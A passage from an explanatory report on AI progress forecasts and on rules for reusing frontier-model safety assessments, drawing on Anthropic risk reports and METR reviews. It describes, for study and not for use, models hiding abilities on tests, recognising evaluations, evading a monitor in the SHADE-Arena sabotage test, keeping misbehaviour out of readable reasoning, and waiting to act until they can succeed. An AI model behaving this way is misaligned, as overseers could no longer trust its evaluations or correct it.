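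Most of the benchmark errors therefore came from forecasters being too cautious about a break they already knew about. That caution was reasonable in early 2025, when only a few models supported the faster trend. It was harder to justify by January 2026, after models had followed that trend for another year. Todd stopped hedging this way by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

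But forecasters who built in a further acceleration often predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described progress speeding up sharply as AI took over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%.

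Forecasters have not always been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence reports that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, before the 2024 acceleration. But Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The misses in Todd's review are also closely related, because the same few advances raised most of the scores. They are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of misses on unrelated questions, so a forecaster shouldn't simply raise every new forecast by the amount the last ones fell short.

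## When can a safety assessment of one model be reused for the next?

Anthropic's first full assessment of whether a model might cause a catastrophe by its own actions took six months and needed information from hundreds of people (Bowman 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). If a developer released a frontier model every two months and repeated this work for each one, three newer models would be out by the time each assessment was finished. Developers therefore need rules for when an earlier conclusion still applies to a newer model.

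Every rule for reusing a safety assessment relies on a reference class, a group of models treated as alike for that purpose. Suppose a policy requires new tests only when a model uses at least four times as much training compute as the last one tested. The old conclusion then applies to a model with three times the compute, on the assumption that whatever made its predecessor safe still holds. Even if that assumption is wrong, the policy doesn't prompt anyone to check it.

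### Compute and the calendar

The earliest policies set numerical thresholds for when new tests were due. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods, so it rises when methods improve as well as when training runs get bigger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

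If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would double every 3.6 months, quadruple every 7.2 months and grow sixfold every 9.3 months. If it grew a hundredfold a year, all three intervals would halve. A rule based on compute therefore requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, but one based on the calendar doesn't. Growth at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as before, so six months now covers about as much progress as a year used to.

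Anthropic loosened its calendar rule in October 2024, requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026 it replaced these triggers with risk reports, due every three to six months, that cover all its models up to a given date. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publicly discuss how the model affects the last report's analysis. This leaves more to judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable.

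Anthropic made a stricter commitment for sabotage by a model, promising to write a risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It did this partly to avoid difficult and subjective assessments of capability, since it is usually easier to decide whether a new model is more capable than Opus 4.5 than whether it has reached a dangerous level.

A report with a cut-off date can also miss new models. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July, so it left out Opus 5. The company released that model on 24 July, three weeks before publishing the report.

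OpenAI dropped its twofold compute rule in April 2025. Its revised framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also applies when OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for example by releasing its weights, if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies as a result. A compute rule would not require a new assessment in that case, because the model itself stays the same.

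### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer skip some work, including independent external evaluation of a given risk, if the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model for that risk. The reference model must generally have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of no difference in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

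The rule is useful mainly for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, since a new flagship nearly always scores higher on something. The code allows a negligible margin of error, and the size of that margin matters. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable older one on ten independent benchmarks. With no margin, the new model would score higher on at least one 99.9% of the time. Even with a margin that the new model would exceed by chance only 5% of the time on each benchmark, it would fail the comparison 40% of the time.

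Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite error, because a much better model may score no higher on them. The code's other conditions provide some protection, but a developer can only account for differences it knows about.

### A conclusion with conditions attached

Anthropic (2025) set out much more detailed conditions in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions was very low but not negligible. The evidence was that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

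Anthropic then listed 13 assumptions behind the conclusion, with examples of events that would put each assumption in doubt unless further investigation resolved the doubt. The conclusion could carry over to a later model if no such event had occurred. The table lists six of the assumptions.

| Assumption | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain from initial training equivalent to five times the compute, relative to the previous covered model in significant use |
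| The alignment audit still works | Better reasoning, by at least three months of early-2025 progress relative to Opus 4, or a new mechanism that moves much more reasoning out of readable text |
| Someone has audited the new model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model without an audit, except for small patches using under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute |
| Tests can detect deceptive abilities | Less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on any sabotage test |
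| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Performance on risky tasks that peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines without a clear explanation |
| People can see what the model does | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |

Some of the other assumptions concern the world outside Anthropic. For example, the conclusion would be in doubt if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. The assessment could therefore become outdated even for Opus 4.

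The fivefold limit applies to each step, not to the total. Three successive models could each use four times as much compute as the last and stay within the limit, although the third would use 64 times as much as Opus 4. The three-month limit is measured from Opus 4, so it could rule out such a series, but three months of progress is hard to measure. At 14 points a year, it would be 3.5 points on ECI, which is less than the 90% margin of about 4.2 points on the difference between two frontier scores.

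The limit on sabotage tests is looser than it looks. In one of these tests, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time when it could reason in a hidden scratchpad, so it failed 74% of the time. A later model would reach the limit by halving that failure rate to 37%, so it could succeed 60% of the time without crossing the limit.

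After a shorter audit and a check for new abilities, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met the conditions for applying the earlier conclusion to it. It decided that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet was more capable and both were more aware of being tested. Both had already been released when Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October 2025.

That is a small result for six months of work, but Anthropic's conditions prevented a real mistake because they covered whether the tests still worked as well as how often the model misbehaved. Under a rule based only on misbehaviour rates, Sonnet 4.5's misleading zero on those tests would have seemed reassuring.

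### What METR could check

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and 4.1, and would be low for any other model that met the conditions. It found no significant problem with the reasoning for extending the conclusion to such models. It found parts of the evidence about Opus 4 less convincing, because the model might recognise tests or pursue bad goals without writing down any reasoning about them.

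METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. Anthropic redacted these estimates from the public report, which METR considered appropriate because competitors could benefit from them. But without the estimates, outsiders can't check whether a new model is within the fivefold limit.

A developer may not notice that its methods have changed. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, which would weaken any test that relies on that reasoning.

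METR recommended that Anthropic predict each model's performance in advance. This would make the assumption of gradual progress easier to test, since a result far from the prediction would show that something unexpected had happened. Without a recorded prediction, people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that a surprising model was roughly what they had expected.

### Conclusions that expire

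If developers consider a model safe because it can't carry out a dangerous plan, they can't reuse that conclusion for a later model that can. Opus 4.6, released less than six months after the pilot report's evidence cut-off, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so Anthropic's claim about unreliable performance still partly held, but it was less reassuring than before.

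A developer can estimate when such a conclusion will expire. Suppose serious sabotage requires a 16-hour task, and the current model can reliably do one-hour tasks. Reaching 16 hours takes four doublings, which is 16 months if the length of task that models can reliably do doubles every four months, and eight months if it doubles every two. If a new assessment takes six months, the developer has to start it by month 10 in the first case and by month 2 in the second. If sabotage requires only an eight-hour task, the conclusion expires one doubling earlier.

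A conclusion about a model's goals may still apply to a more capable successor. METR (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim, in its report on Opus 4.6, that any model it trains in the near future under its current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Because this claim is about models trained in a certain way, it could still hold after a large increase in capability. But it depends heavily on how earlier models behaved, and good behaviour is weak evidence if models would misbehave only once they could succeed.

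METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have this evidence and has to rely on the record of older models.

The evidence that models couldn't automate research was getting weaker. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all said a model couldn't do their work, up to about 17% of their colleagues might disagree. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including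 its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that its results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It based this partly on trends and earlier models, along with a little information from Anthropic. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on trends, earlier models and what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). When tests become too easy, evaluators have to rely more on the old trend, even though they are then least able to tell whether a new model has broken from it.

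Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cited experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the new ones. It also listed as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February.

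On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

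By then, more than three months had passed since the report's cut-off date of 15 July. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models could finish would have grown by about 80%. A reader who applied the October verdict to Anthropic's newest models would probably have been relying on a limit that was well out of date.

### A threshold within the margin of error

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

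According to Cotra, the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

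The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If the estimate was about as uncertain as METR's later figure for Anthropic's acceleration, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, there was a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. A company that wanted to act once that chance reached 10% would have to do so at an estimate of about 1.6. A policy therefore needs to specify both the threshold and how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before the company acts.

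### Which triggers would catch a break?

Developers can require a new assessment after a change in compute, benchmark scores or training methods, after a fixed time, or when they observe worrying behaviour. With any of these triggers, they will still reuse some assessments that no longer apply and redo some unnecessarily.

| Trigger | Breaks it would catch | Breaks it would miss | Unnecessary retests |
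|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Jumps from much larger training runs | Changes in behaviour, tools or how agents work together | Large runs that add little |
| Benchmark score | Capability gains from any cause | Changes in behaviour, and gains on saturated tests | Lucky scores, or tuning to the benchmark |
| Elapsed time | Slow changes, such as new jailbreaks or wider use | Sudden jumps between assessments | Cases where nothing has changed |
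| Change of method | New causes, before they affect scores | Sudden effects of scaling up an old method, and changes nobody noticed | Many, since most new models involve some new method |
| Observed behaviour | Failures nobody predicted | Rare failures, and those a model hides or holds back | Isolated oddities among millions of conversations |

Developers can apply a compute rule before training starts. A rule requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in compute would probably have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five times as large as Anthropic's earlier models, judging by its price. But a compute rule would be a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, because that depends mainly on how much effort developers put into safeguards. Effective compute also accounts for better methods, but developers have to estimate it partly from performance, so it is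 harder to know before training.

Benchmark scores are a more direct measure of capability, but they are noisy. If a policy required a new assessment after a measured gain of 4 ECI points, it would miss half of the models that were truly 4 points better than their predecessors. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would reduce the misses to about 22%, but would also flag about 22% of models that were no better.

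Regular checks can find problems unrelated to any new model. According to the commentary on the August risk report, Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its misuse classifiers for eleven months, and then revised its rating of some chemical and biological risks for the worse. No rule based on compute or capability would have required a check. An assessment every three months could have found the gap much sooner if it retested the safeguards instead of repeating the earlier findings.

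The agents' unexpected communication in May might have served as a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had triggered a new assessment, testers would have had a reason to study groups of agents. But developers can't investigate every oddity, so they have to decide which are serious enough.

Using all five triggers together would catch more breaks but also lead to more unnecessary assessments. If each trigger independently led to an unnecessary assessment for one model in ten, 41% of models would get at least one. Developers can reduce this extra work by starting with a short audit, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.1, and doing the full assessment only if they find a relevant difference. The short audit has to examine the tests' weaknesses as well as the model's scores, or a model like Sonnet 4.5 could pass it by recognising the tests.

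How often a developer should repeat the full assessment also depends on what it can detect. If missing a dangerous break would cost 50 times as much as a full assessment, and the assessment would certainly reveal the break in time, repeating it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break is above 2%. If the assessment would reveal only half of such breaks, the threshold rises to 4%. If a model could recognise every test and was waiting to act until it could succeed, repeating the same assessment would be useless, and the developer would need different evidence or tighter limits on what the model can do.
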